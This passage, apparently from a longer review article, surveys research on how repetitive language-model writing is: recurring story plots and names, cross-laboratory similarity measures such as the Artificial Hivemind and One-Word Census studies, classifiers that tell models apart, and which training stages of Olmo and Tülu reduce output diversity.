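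Hamilton and Mimno also searched for the source of the lighthouse pattern in the training data of Olmo 3, which Ai2 publishes. The pretraining text didn't explain the pattern, since "Elara" appeared only about once per million words. Only about 4% of the 78,958 stories in the data for later training stages contained any of the 11 words. The share was 3.0% in the supervised fine-tuning examples, 8.0% among the preferred answers for preference optimisation and 10.9% in the reinforcement-learning data.

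Many of the preferred answers are a larger model's output, which no judge had picked, so the rise may not mean that judges favour lighthouse stories. The names could have come from that model's prose. Elara already appears 108 times per million words in the later-stage stories, but practically never in the novels.

Olmo uses the name about 60 times as often as that. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that a small number of examples had a disproportionate influence, and they speculate that training steers the model away from the copyrighted characters and adult content in many of the other stories. Much of the training fiction answers specific requests, often for fan fiction about existing characters, so it teaches the model little about what to write when the user asks for nothing in particular. This simpler explanation may account for part of the gap. The proper comparison would be with training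 stories written for equally unspecific prompts.

### Recurring plots

Stories that share a setting, such as a lighthouse, can still have different plots. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) describes a study by Rettberg and Wigers that found a recurring plot in 11,800 stories from one model and one prompt. Typically the hero lives in or returns to a small town and settles a minor conflict by reviving a tradition and organising community events. The researchers could recognise this plot by reading, but comparing plots across many prompts requires a measure that ignores wording.

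Xu and colleagues built one, the Sui Generis score. They divide a story into segments of 30 or 50 words. At each point before a given segment, a model continues the story in 20 different ways, and GPT-4 checks whether each continuation contains a development similar to the segment's. The score for that point is −log *p*, where *p* is the share of continuations that do. The segment's final score is a weighted average over all the earlier points. The earliest points get the most weight because a development that the model already produces from the first few lines is especially predictable.

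A development found in half of the continuations scores 0.7, and one found in 1 of 20 scores 3.0. In the paper's worked example, segments that apparently had no match receive a score of 13.8, the value for a frequency of one in a million. Average scores therefore depend mostly on how many developments appear in none of the model's continuations.

The test used 50 stories from Reddit's r/WritingPrompts forum, 50 plot summaries of television episodes, and stories that GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B wrote from the same starting points. The human stories scored clearly higher than the models' stories, and more than 6 points higher than Llama's. Xu and colleagues then scored some of Llama's stories against continuations by GPT-4. The scores rose by only 0.6 points for the television plots and 1.6 for the Reddit prompts, though they should have risen to near the human level if Llama's plots had been unique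 to Llama.

On 20 pairs of plot segments, GPT-4's verdicts had a rank correlation of 0.85 with those of four human judges. Embedding similarity reached 0.50, and self-BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, reached 0.33. The sample is small, but the measure of wording did worst, as the four clock openings would suggest.

Xu and colleagues found a difference of 7 to 9 percentage points between models and people in how steeply a story's score falls after a surprising development. For television plots, the drop was 9.1% for GPT-4 and 0.4% for people. Xu and colleagues attribute this to pacing, since the models tend to introduce a mystery and then rush to resolve it. Mozo Quesada and colleagues miscite the difference as a gap in plot diversity of "7 to 9 times".

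The Sui Generis score is limited because it compares human stories only with a model's continuations, not with stories by other people. A human plot can score high because it differs from GPT-4's, even if many other people would have come up with it. GPT-4 and Llama 3 are also old models now.

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared people's stories with each other and used newer models. For each of 44 prompts from r/WritingPrompts, the study took two human stories of 200 to 300 words, both with at least 100 upvotes. The stories were posted within 15 minutes of each other, which left little time for one writer to borrow from the other. Ten models, ranging from Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 to three training checkpoints of a small Olmo 3, also wrote two stories per prompt. A judge read a reference story and two candidates, and picked the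 candidate whose narrative was closer to the reference.

People judged 100 of these triplets, with two judges for each, and the two agreed on 86%. When a model had written the reference, judges chose a story by a different model over a human one 91% of the time. This is the fairest comparison in the study because all three stories have different authors, so no model's story is compared with another of its own. When a person had written the reference, judges still chose the model's story over the other human story in 8 of 11 triplets, but a sample this small could easily give that result by chance.

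For a larger test, GPT-5 summarized every story's theme, events and outcome, and the researchers compared embeddings of these summaries across 53,240 triplets. This method agreed with the human judges 82% of the time. When the reference story was by a model, the human candidate was closer to it than the model candidate in only 9% to 17% of cases. The human candidate was closer to a human reference 30.8% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if human stories were as close to each other as to the models' stories.

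Thennal D K and Hatzel suggest that the strongest models write something like the average human story, which would explain why a person's story resembles a machine's more than it resembles another person's. If human stories are points scattered independently around a centre, the average squared distance between two of them is twice the average squared distance from one of them to the centre. A story at the centre is therefore usually a closer match for any human story than another human story is, although no human wrote anything quite like it.

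The small Olmo models also fit this picture. GPT-5 judged directly whether a human story or a model's story was closer to a human reference, and the researchers kept only its most confident verdicts. Human stories won 6.8% of these contests against the four strongest models and exactly 50% against the Olmo checkpoints. The small models' stories also resembled each other, but they lay to one side of the human stories, about as far from any human story as human stories are from one another.

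Another possible reason is that models follow the prompt more closely than people do, so their stories share its content. Thennal D K and Hatzel ran a version of the test in which the three stories came from three different prompts, so following the prompt could not by itself make them alike. Human-written candidates did better in this version, winning up to 31.9% of the time with model-written references, but that is still well below half. The prompt seems to explain some of the similarity but leaves much of it unexplained.

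The study used GPT-5 in all three of its automatic methods, as a judge, as a summariser and as the source of labels for a smaller judging model. If GPT-5 is more sensitive to differences between human stories than between machine-written ones, all three methods would have the same error. The human judgments support the same conclusion, but there are only 100 of them. The human stories are also popular amateur pieces of under 300 words, which is long enough for a premise and a twist but not for much plot.

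### Over-explained themes and tidy plots

Russell and colleagues used longer stories by published authors. They took 10,272 short stories from anthologies in Books3, a large collection of e-books, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write a prompt that could have led to each one. Five models then wrote stories from those prompts: Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. Stories in the full collection average about 4,750 words.

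To describe how the stories are told, the researchers had GPT-5.1 compare structured outlines of 600 of them and propose questions whose answers differed between the human and model versions. They merged duplicates, leaving 304 questions, such as how explicitly a story states its moral (on a scale from 1 to 5) or how often it jumps in time. Gemini 3 Flash answered them for every story. In a check of 240 answers, people agreed closely with Gemini (0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

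The models' stories explain their themes more, and their narrators more often comment on the meaning of events. They tend to follow a single line of action to a neat resolution that the protagonist brings about by choice. The human stories move around in time more, leave the protagonist's choices more morally ambiguous, mention real books and other works by name, and contain more revelations that force the reader to reinterpret earlier scenes. In the earlier example, a typical model version would have Ines repair her father's clock, forgive him, and then reflect that some things have to stop before they can start again. (This ending is invented.)

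A classifier using only the answers to the 257 questions unrelated to style separated human from model stories with an F1 score of 93.2%, a measure that combines misses and false alarms. Editing the model stories for style didn't make them harder to identify, and the score for the edited stories was 93.9%. Human and model stories therefore differ in how they are told, not only in the phrases that Paech and colleagues counted.

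When plotted by their answers to the questions, the five models' stories form a tight cluster while the human stories spread more widely, which suggests that the models' stories are less varied. A classifier's ability to tell the two groups apart doesn't show this, because it could also separate Victorian from modern short stories even if both groups were varied. GPT-5.1 had also proposed the questions because they distinguished the groups, though the researchers kept those 600 stories out of the main collection.

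Russell and colleagues also ranked stories by how rare their combination of narrative choices was. The average human story ranked at the 71st percentile and the average model story at the 49th. If the ranking covers the whole collection, part of this gap comes from the mix of stories in it. The collection has five model stories for every human one, so human habits would look rare even if people were as repetitive as models.

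The reconstructed prompts may also widen the difference. The human authors never saw them, but the models were given a short summary of a finished story, which naturally emphasizes its theme and main plot. A model that spells out the theme and leaves out digressions may be doing what the prompt implies.

The five models' stories can still be told apart. A second classifier used the same non-style questions to sort stories by six possible sources (the five models and the human authors). Its average F1 was 68.4%, compared with about 17% for guessing. Claude's plots escalate unusually little, GPT often moves events along through gossip, and Gemini tends to describe characters from the outside.

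## Do models from different laboratories sound alike?

The five models that Russell and colleagues studied tell stories in similar ways but can still be distinguished. Both findings bear on the complaint that assistants from competing laboratories now sound the same, by which people usually mean their tone, phrasing and layout. Researchers have mostly measured whether different models choose the same ideas or the same words, which is easier, and they disagree about the best-known result.

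### Time is a river

For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) searched real conversations in WildChat for requests with many acceptable answers and collected 26,070 of them in a dataset called Infinity-Chat. The main experiments used 100 that people had checked. One was a request for a metaphor about time, and another was for a motto for a social media page about wealth and self-help. The researchers tested more than 70 models and describe 25 in detail. Each model answered every prompt 50 times, with sampling settings that allowed its answers to vary.

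One model's answers to the same prompt had an average embedding similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 0.82 with Alibaba's Qwen-Max and 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Answers to unrelated prompts scored 0.1 to 0.2.

Some of the wording matched too. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two models wrote identical mottos for the self-help page, but both were versions of Qwen, so this match is weak evidence that models from different laboratories sound alike.

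In the most widely known example, the metaphor about time, Jiang and colleagues plotted the 1,250 answers in two dimensions and saw one large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". For each prompt, they also took the 50 answers most similar to one another and counted how many models had written them. The average was about 8 of the 25 models. It would be 1 if each model's answers closely resembled only its own other answers. They suggest shared data or model-written training text as possible causes, but did not test either.

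### How similar is 0.8?

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the metaphor test with 15 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, most of them newer. They had Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, label what each of the 750 answers compared time to. They did the same for 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues shared from 43 of the original models.

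A river appears in 80.5% of the new answers and 90.2% of the original ones. The weaver, supposedly the second cluster, appears in only 13.6% and 3.3% respectively. The other answers compare time to a sculptor, a pickpocket, a glacier and many other things, so one metaphor dominates and many others are rare. A two-dimensional plot can easily hide the rare ones. In the new data, two dimensions captured only 25% to 41% of the variation, depending on the topic and the embedding model.

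This correction doesn't make the models look less alike. Two answers drawn at random both mention a river about 81% of the time in the original data and about 65% of the time in the new data. Many of the less common metaphors in the new data also come from five models that often listed several. Among the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, 85.1% used the river.

However, time may be an unusually uniform topic. Schaeffer and colleagues tried 11 other topics, including love, silence and the Internet, and each model's answers about time were more alike than its answers about any of the others. The river is also an old metaphor for time, which they trace to Heraclitus, and people might choose it nearly as often as models do. Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowdworkers but didn't use the results because they suspected that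 language models had written most of the submissions.

Their other main objection is about what counts as a high similarity score. "Time is a river" and "time is a thief" express different ideas, but both are short metaphors about time in the same register, so their embeddings will be fairly close. To find out how close, Schaeffer and colleagues compared pairs of the original answers that gave different ideas in response to the same prompt. They sorted the answers by idea once with Claude's labels and once with an algorithm that groups nearby embeddings.

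| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | not reported | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas according to Claude | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same prompt, different groups according to the algorithm | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same prompt, any ideas (Jiang and colleagues) | not reported | 81% | 61% |

A score above 0.8 is therefore poor evidence that two answers share an idea. Pairs of the original answers still score above 0.8 about two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas, which Schaeffer and colleagues accept as a real but smaller effect.

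But we can learn little about different laboratories from this remaining effect. The 61% comes from comparing a model's answers with other answers by the same model, under an alternative sampling method. It also seems to be a share of the averages for each prompt, although Jiang and colleagues describe it as a share of pairs. For answers by different models, it is better to compare their average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 with the medians of 0.70 to 0.72 for different ideas about one topic. By that rough standard, some pairs of models are hardly more alike than two different ideas, while others exceed that level by about 0.1. The two sets of figures come from different selections of models and prompts, so a difference of a few hundredths may mean nothing.

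The standard also comes from text written by language models. If all assistants share a voice, that voice will also make answers with different ideas more similar, so the comparison will cancel out part of the similarity people complain about. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge this and say that only human answers could settle the question. They found that one model's answers to two different prompts were no closer (0.111) than two models' answers to different prompts (0.109). So these embeddings barely reflect a model's own style when the topic changes, and they may also barely reflect a style that all models share.

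The count of 8 models has a similar problem. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that 50 answers drawn at random would include about 22 of the 25 models, so 8 is closer to complete separation than to complete mixing. Some of the 25 models also come from the same company. To interpret the count, we would need the same count for 25 people who each gave 50 answers.

### What models choose when one word is enough

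Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, counts exact matches instead of using embeddings. Parikh asked 105 models from more than twenty laboratories to name one member of each of 95 categories, such as a tree or a cheese, and to pick any word. Each model answered all 96 prompts eight times, in separate conversations.

Oak made up 95% of the answers for trees, hammer 95% for tools and rose 92% for flowers. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer accounted for at least 80% of answers, and in the median category the top answer had 58%. Agreement was weaker where no example is an obvious choice. Honesty, the most common answer for virtues, had only 23%.

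When asked simply to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. The word's frequency in ordinary text can't explain this, since 112 of the 122 different words they gave are more common. Even when the models didn't give the most common answer, they often gave the same alternative. Mustard, for example, made up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup. When Parikh asked an earlier panel of 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan.

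Parikh compared the models with people on 20 of the categories, using a 2004 study in which American students listed members of each category. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' first answers in 18 of the 20. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. Only 31% of the students listed oak as their first tree. Orange was the first fruit for 14% of them, but the models gave it in just 3 of 828 answers.

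This is better evidence than the similarity scores because it includes a human baseline, though the two tasks differed. The students listed as many examples as they could, while the models gave one. Each model answered eight times, so a model that repeated itself would make the group look more uniform. To check this, Parikh gave each model one vote in the 14 categories with full human data. The top answer still got 75% of the models' votes, against 34% of the people's. The students were a narrow group, and a broader one would probably have varied more.

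Parikh also measured how much each model's answers differ from those of the others. Each answer's score is −log₂ of its probability among all the other models' answers, with a small correction for answers that no other model gave. Each additional bit means the other models are half as likely to give the same answer. Models tuned for personas or by online communities, such as Hermes and MythoMax, were the most divergent group, averaging 2.50 bits. Small open models averaged 2.33 bits, and models from the large American laboratories averaged 1.54. The most divergent model was Microsoft's Phi-4, at 5.30 bits, and 32% of its answers were unique to it.

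Some of this divergence disappears when a model has to give its most likely answer instead of sampling one. WizardLM-2, another of the community-tuned models, then went from fifth most divergent to least divergent. Its most likely answers were apparently the same as the other models', but it sampled more widely. Reasoning before answering also made models' answers more conventional. Of the 25 models whose reasoning can be switched off, 22 gave more unusual answers without it.

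Later training can substantially change how conventional a model is, even when the pretraining is the same. DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 come from the same pretrained model, but V3-0324 scored 1.61 bits and V3.2, which was trained further, scored 3.23. In the open models whose successive training stages Parikh could test, the largest shift towards the common answers came with supervised fine-tuning.

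Models from many laboratories most often give the same one-word answers, even when any of hundreds would do. A story involves many such choices, from the hero's occupation to the setting. But one-word answers don't measure tone, layout or how a plot develops, as Parikh says. They may also overstate how similar longer texts are. Parikh cites work by Yang and colleagues which found that assistant training narrows the first few tokens of a reply the most, and a one-word answer consists only of those tokens.

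The instruction to use one word had little effect on the most popular choices. Without it, oak still came first in 95% of the replies about trees. Names were an exception. Picasso was the most popular painter when the answer had to be one word, but Vincent van Gogh was more popular otherwise. There is less evidence about tone. Parikh cites a 2026 study by Gueorguieva and colleagues that comes closer to what people mean by a shared voice. In it, six models used the same template for empathetic replies.

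### Creativity tests and three years of releases

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three standard creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people. In the alternative uses test, they listed creative uses for a book, a fork, a table, a hammer and a pair of trousers. In the forward flow test, they started from one word and gave the next word that came to mind, then the next, up to 20. In the divergent association task, they tried to name ten nouns as unrelated to each other as possible.

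For the main comparison, the researchers kept only seven models, each from a different developer. They turned each set of answers into an embedding and measured the cosine distance between sets. The distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity, so a higher figure means more variety.

| Test | Average distance between models | Average distance between people |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative uses | 0.459 | 0.738 |
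| Forward flow | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Divergent association | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The models' individual answers were about as original as the people's. The models scored slightly higher than people on the tests of alternative uses and divergent association, and slightly lower on forward flow. Someone who saw only one model's list of uses for a fork would have no reason to find it unimaginative.

Part of the gap could come from the form of the answers, because the models at first described each use in more words than people did. Wenger and Kenett reworded the prompt until the lengths roughly matched, and the distance between models rose only from 0.427 to 0.459. When they kept only the one-word uses, the distance was 0.708 between models and 0.850 between people. So form explains some of the gap, but apparently not all of it. Form is even less likely to explain the gap on the divergent association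 task, where everyone gives ten single nouns.

They also asked five models from Meta's Llama family for alternative uses of ten objects. The average distance was 0.441 between the Llama models and 0.445 between unrelated models. This difference is far from statistically significant, though a sample of five models could easily miss a small one. On this task, switching to another company's model seems to have offered little more variety than switching to another Llama model. A version of the study appeared in March 2026 as *Large language models are homogeneously creative*.

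The models in the 2025 version are now old. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) looked for a trend across 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, using the alternative uses test and the 100 prompts from Infinity-Chat. It sorted the models into nine release periods and, within each period, compared only models from different companies.

The average distance fell from about 0.50 in the first period to below 0.40 in the last on the alternative-uses prompts, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on the Infinity-Chat prompts. To check whether a single company was responsible, the researchers repeated the analysis 1,000 times with one randomly chosen model per company in each period. The distance fell every time on both sets of prompts.

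The larger of the two declines is hard to interpret. Patel and colleagues embedded each model's whole list of uses as one text. If newer models write longer lists, the lists will share more of the obvious uses, and the distance between them will fall even if the models' ideas are no more alike. They leave checks on response length for future work. The slope also depends most on the earliest periods, which contain few models. Users would be unlikely to notice the smaller decline, on the Infinity-Chat prompts. Because the study used one answer per model per prompt, it can't separate a change in a model's most likely idea from a change in how much its answers vary.

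Parikh's results on the same question are mixed. Across successive releases from six major companies, the GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional, some of the latest Claude models became less so, and DeepSeek's scores went up and down. Parikh found no clear overall trend after separating small models from large ones. It therefore seems safer to say that models from different companies make similar choices than that they are steadily becoming more alike.

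### How a classifier tells them apart

Models from five laboratories answer prompts differently enough that a classifier can usually tell which one wrote an answer. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on 10,000 answers each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, all to the same set of prompts. On new answers it identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

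The researchers then tried to remove the features that identified each model. Shuffling the words of each answer hardly reduced accuracy, so which words a model uses, and how often, must account for much of the signal. The classifier was still right more than 90% of the time after another model had paraphrased or translated the answers, so the signal isn't only in the wording. For four smaller assistants, accuracy was 96.3% on ordinary answers, 93.0% when the prompt limited the length and 91.4% when it ruled out lists and bold text. The first token alone gave about 50% accuracy, because models differ in how they tend to open an answer, for example with "Certainly!" or "Based on the text".

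Sun and colleagues could also tell apart the base versions of the four smaller assistants with 87.3% accuracy. Assistant training evidently didn't erase the differences between these models and may have added to them. The comparison is rough, because the base models were continuing web pages while the assistants were answering requests.

These results are compatible with the others because a similarity score averages over everything in two texts, so a small difference hardly affects it. A classifier instead learns which differences are consistent and adds them up.

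Suppose that writing a text involves 200 small, independent choices, each between a common option and a rarer one. Model A takes the common option 90% of the time and Model B takes it 80% of the time. On average, a text by A and a text by B will agree on 74% of their choices (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). Two texts by the same model will agree on 75%, averaged over the two models, so by this measure texts by different models are almost as similar as texts by the same model. Models that took each option half the time would agree on only 50%.

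Model A will nevertheless choose the common option about 180 times per text, and Model B about 160. The standard deviations are only 4.2 and 5.7, so the two totals seldom overlap. Although the two models are much more like each other than like the other writers, a classifier that only counted common options would identify the right model about 98% of the time.

The differences between real models are clearer than this. Sun and colleagues measured word overlap between answers to the same prompt on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was 0.66 for two answers by the same model and 0.50 for answers by two different models. They describe ChatGPT as preferring detailed explanations and Claude as more concise and direct, differences of voice that a reader could notice.

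The lighthouse stories that Hamilton and Mimno collected show both similarities and differences between models. A lighthouse strongly suggests that a model wrote the story but does little to show which one, whereas a name such as Elias or Mara points to a particular model. Parikh similarly found that, in the one-word answers, models from the same family shared particular rare answers more often than their general tendency to avoid popular ones would predict.

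A classifier can detect differences between assistants that most readers may miss. When Sun and colleagues trained the classifier on as few as 10 samples, it correctly identified which of the four smaller assistants had written a text only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Someone who has read a handful of answers from each assistant may well think they all sound the same.

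## Which training stage loses the variety

To find out when a model became repetitive, researchers can compare checkpoints from successive stages of its training. They give every checkpoint the same prompts, collect many answers to each prompt, and look for the stage at which the answers become more alike. Ai2 publishes such checkpoints for several model families, including OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 (which starts from Meta's Llama 3.1).

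Comparing checkpoints from one model family avoids most of the differences that complicate comparisons between released models, because the checkpoints share their architecture and pretraining. The comparison can show at which stage a model lost variety, but it seldom shows why, because each stage combines new data with a new training method and starts from the model that the earlier stages produced. The change from the base model to the next checkpoint is also hard to measure. A base model continues text instead of answering requests, so researchers often have to prompt it differently from the later checkpoints.

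### An early dispute about OpenAI's models

The first arguments about which training stage loses the variety concerned models whose training OpenAI had not fully explained. Parikh credits the earliest description of mode collapse in assistants to Janus's 2022 post "Mysteries of mode collapse". OpenAI's text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97 when asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, and Janus linked this kind of habit to RLHF. It later emerged that OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on highly rated answers, without reinforcement learning.

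Critics of the post then tried text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, and found that it didn't strongly favor 97. On the few prompts they tested, the base model wasn't consistently more varied than either assistant. These results made SFT look like a likelier cause than RLHF, but the test covered only single numbers. Some users who wrote poems with both assistants found the RLHF model much more repetitive. A model can also spread probability across many words at each step and still end every story with a wedding.

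More systematic work again pointed to RLHF. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2024), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues found that models' answers varied less after RLHF than after SFT. Karouzos and colleagues note that this applied both to repeated answers to one prompt and to answers to different prompts. They also list later studies that disagree about which stage causes the loss. One attributed the loss in stories to DPO, another attributed the loss in creative tasks to the reward step, and a third attributed the loss in reasoning to SFT.

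### Two routes through Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues suspected that the training data mattered more than the method. They tested 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, including summaries, programming, mathematics, opinion questions and stories. Most tasks had 500 prompts, and each checkpoint answered every prompt 16 times. They measured semantic diversity mainly by the average cosine distance between the embeddings of the 16 answers to each prompt.

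The checkpoints belong to three lines. Think (the reasoning version) and Instruct went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. RL-Zero skipped SFT and DPO and kept 93% of the base model's diversity. The table shows how much of the base model's diversity Think and Instruct had left after each stage.

| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 100% | 100% |
| After SFT | 38% | 62% |
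| After DPO | 34% | 39% |
| After reinforcement learning | 38% | 34% |

Think lost 62 points at SFT, lost 4 more at DPO and regained 4 in reinforcement learning. Two models, DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, wrote the roughly 2.3 million reasoning traces and answers used for SFT. The researchers removed the reasoning before comparing answers. They attribute the drop to the similarity of the two teachers' answers, but they had no version of Think with more teachers for comparison. The loss was largest, at 78% to 79%, on value-laden conversations and on questions that invite popular misconceptions.

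Instruct's SFT started from the Think checkpoint, in which an earlier round of SFT had reduced variety to 38%. This second round raised it to 62%, so SFT doesn't always reduce variety.

Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the recovery came from a wider range of sources, listing GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. However, Ai2 had replaced answers from the two older models with answers from GPT-4.1, so the chat examples may have been less mixed than that list suggests. The Instruct examples also left out the reasoning traces and added function calls, and either change might have contributed to the recovery.

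DPO lowered Instruct's diversity by 23 points and Think's by only 4. The researchers attribute the difference to Think having little diversity left to lose. That is probably part of the reason, but DPO also removed a larger share of Instruct's remaining diversity, 37% compared with about 11% for Think. Unless losses shrink sharply as a model approaches some minimum level of diversity, something else about Instruct's DPO must have mattered.

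The AI judge may be one cause. The two lines drew on the same pool of prompts, but Ai2 added multi-turn conversations and pairs scored by a GPT judge to the Instruct data. It also turned off the reasoning mode. Isolating the judge's effect would require training the same Instruct checkpoint with and without the judged pairs, and none of the 13 checkpoints allows that comparison.

The reinforcement-learning stage doesn't isolate the effect of a judge either. Most of its prompts had verifiable rewards, which is how Karouzos and colleagues describe the stage's rewards in both lines, but a Qwen judge scored the answers to the chat prompts. The whole stage had a small average effect in both lines.

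Training with a program that only checks whether answers are right can also reduce a model's diversity, and some of the largest losses involved no judgment of quality. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, reinforcement learning removed 37 points of Instruct's diversity. Among the RL-Zero models, the ones rewarded for following precise instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity on average, but the ones rewarded for working code kept 88%.

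Some of the lost variety was undesirable, because the base model had given many different wrong answers to mathematics problems. When the researchers compared only correct answers, 57% to 64% of the drop in diversity remained in mathematics, but less than 10% remained on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. Researchers can't filter stories for correctness in the same way.

The researchers also tested whether Think's answers were alike because the model reasoned before answering. When they made it skip the reasoning, its accuracy fell by as much as 32% on some tasks, but the variety of its answers hardly changed. Diversity did rise slightly for stories, by 0.046 on a scale where the base model scored 0.54.

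### Better-rated stories that vary less

The base model's answers varied most on story prompts. Its 16 stories per prompt had an average Vendi score of 6.9, equivalent to about seven entirely different stories. After all three stages, both Think and Instruct scored about 2.6. The average distance between stories fell from 0.54 to about 0.20. But Think's wording became more varied, with its score for distinct word sequences rising from 0.23 to 0.80. The four clock openings likewise tell the same story in different sentences.

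An AI judge, GPT-4.1-mini, chose stories by the narrower models, Think and Instruct, over the base model's more than 97% of the time. It chose stories by RL-Zero, which had kept nearly all its variety, over the base model's only about half the time. Small base models often drift or repeat themselves when asked for a story, so some of the base model's 6.9 effective stories were probably not worth reading.

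The win rate can't show whether the loss of variety was worthwhile. The judge compares one story from each model at a time, so it would give the same verdict if a model's other 15 stories were copies of that one. The comparison also leaves out the most useful alternative, a model that writes as well as Think and varies as much as the base model.

*Narrative Flattening* gives the base model a task that suits it better, which is continuing a story written by a person. The researchers cut stories off after 40%, 60%, 80% or 90% of the text and had four checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo each write the rest five times. They used 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 from writing workshops and 100 from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish fiction. They compared the models' endings with the human author's own.

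They measured how evenly a story moves between themes by embedding each sentence and calculating its distance to the next. They divided the standard deviation of these distances by their mean. The result is high if an author lingers on a subject and then jumps to another, and low if the distances are all about the same. For style, they used embeddings trained to ignore content. The table gives results for the *New Yorker* stories, with "RL" standing for reinforcement learning.

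| Measure | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of theme | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Variance in style across stories (human = 1) | 1 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Variance in style across continuations of one opening (base = 1) | not applicable | 1 | 0.83 | 0.37–0.43 | 0.37–0.43 |

In the second row, SFT caused almost all of the loss relative to the base model. But the base model's style varied six times as much as the human authors' did, which seems closer to instability than to range. SFT brought the variation down to 84% of the human level, and DPO then cut it to about half. There is therefore more reason to blame DPO when the checkpoints are compared with human authors.

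The third row, which measures how much one model's continuations of the same opening vary, also points to DPO. SFT removed only 17% of that variety, but more than half was gone by the end of DPO. The evidence about DPO is also cleaner, because the prompt format didn't change during that stage. The base model received only the story's opening, whereas the later checkpoints received it with an instruction in chat format, so the drop after SFT combines the effects of SFT and the new prompt.

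The emotional content also changed. In *Narrative Flattening*, a classifier labelled the emotional content of each sentence. Conflict appeared in about 20% of sentences in the human endings, 47% in the base model's and 7.5% in those written after the last training stage. For surprise or curiosity, the shares were about 21%, 33% and 13%, and for no particular emotion, about 29%, 13% and 45%. The model therefore started out more dramatic than the human writers and ended up flatter than them. In the clock example, the final model might have Ines spend most of her story calmly examining the mechanism.

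This overshoot may be partly specific to OLMo. The researchers also compared the base and finished versions of three other models. The combined share for conflict and for surprise or curiosity fell from 67.6% to 38.9% for Qwen2.5-32B, from 68.4% to 35.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 55.1% to 32.8% for Gemma 3 12B. The human share was 41%, which is close to Qwen's final share and about twice OLMo's.

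After training, OLMo also adapted less to the kind of story it was continuing. The largest difference in style between two of the three human collections was 0.61 on the study's scale, but the final model's continuations of those same collections differed by 0.01. A user who supplies the opening of a literary story apparently gets much the same style as one who supplies the opening of an amateur story. The continuations were closer to the two amateur collections, but nobody has tested whether readers would notice or mind the difference.

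### What the base model already preferred

A later training stage can reveal a preference the model already had. To look for this, Parikh gave checkpoints from three model families the one-word prompts, which ask for a tree, a cheese and so on, 20 times each. The table shows how often each checkpoint gave the answer that was most common among the 105 released models.

| Model | Base | SFT | DPO | RL |
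|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

The largest change came during supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in all three model families, and each model's own answers also became less varied at that stage. But the base models were continuing raw text, and some of their output didn't answer the question, so part of the change may just be that SFT taught them to name a tree when asked for one.

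To get around this, Parikh took the released models' top answers in each category, about six on average, and compared the probabilities that each checkpoint gave them. The base models already ranked the most popular answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. For Olmo 3.1 32B, the figure was 68% both before and after SFT, but the favourite's share of the probability among the candidates rose from 0.44 to 0.58. So the preference for oak probably came from pretraining, and SFT strengthened it.

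When asked 199 times to pick a word, the Olmo 3.1 32B base model never chose "serendipity". After SFT it was the most common answer, at 14%, and its share then fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning. The word appears in only 395 of about 2.15 million SFT examples, but some of those include an artificial tool that returns random words, and it returns "serendipity" most often. Those examples may explain why the model picked the word, though Parikh didn't retrain the model without them. The two smaller models never gave the word at any stage.

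Random numbers offer a more exact test because the set of valid answers is known. In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) tested checkpoints of OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 on 15 such tasks, including dice rolls and random digits. They worded each request in 100 ways, including "According to my calculations, the number is" and a drum roll before a lucky number. For each wording, they collected 2,000 valid answers from each checkpoint.

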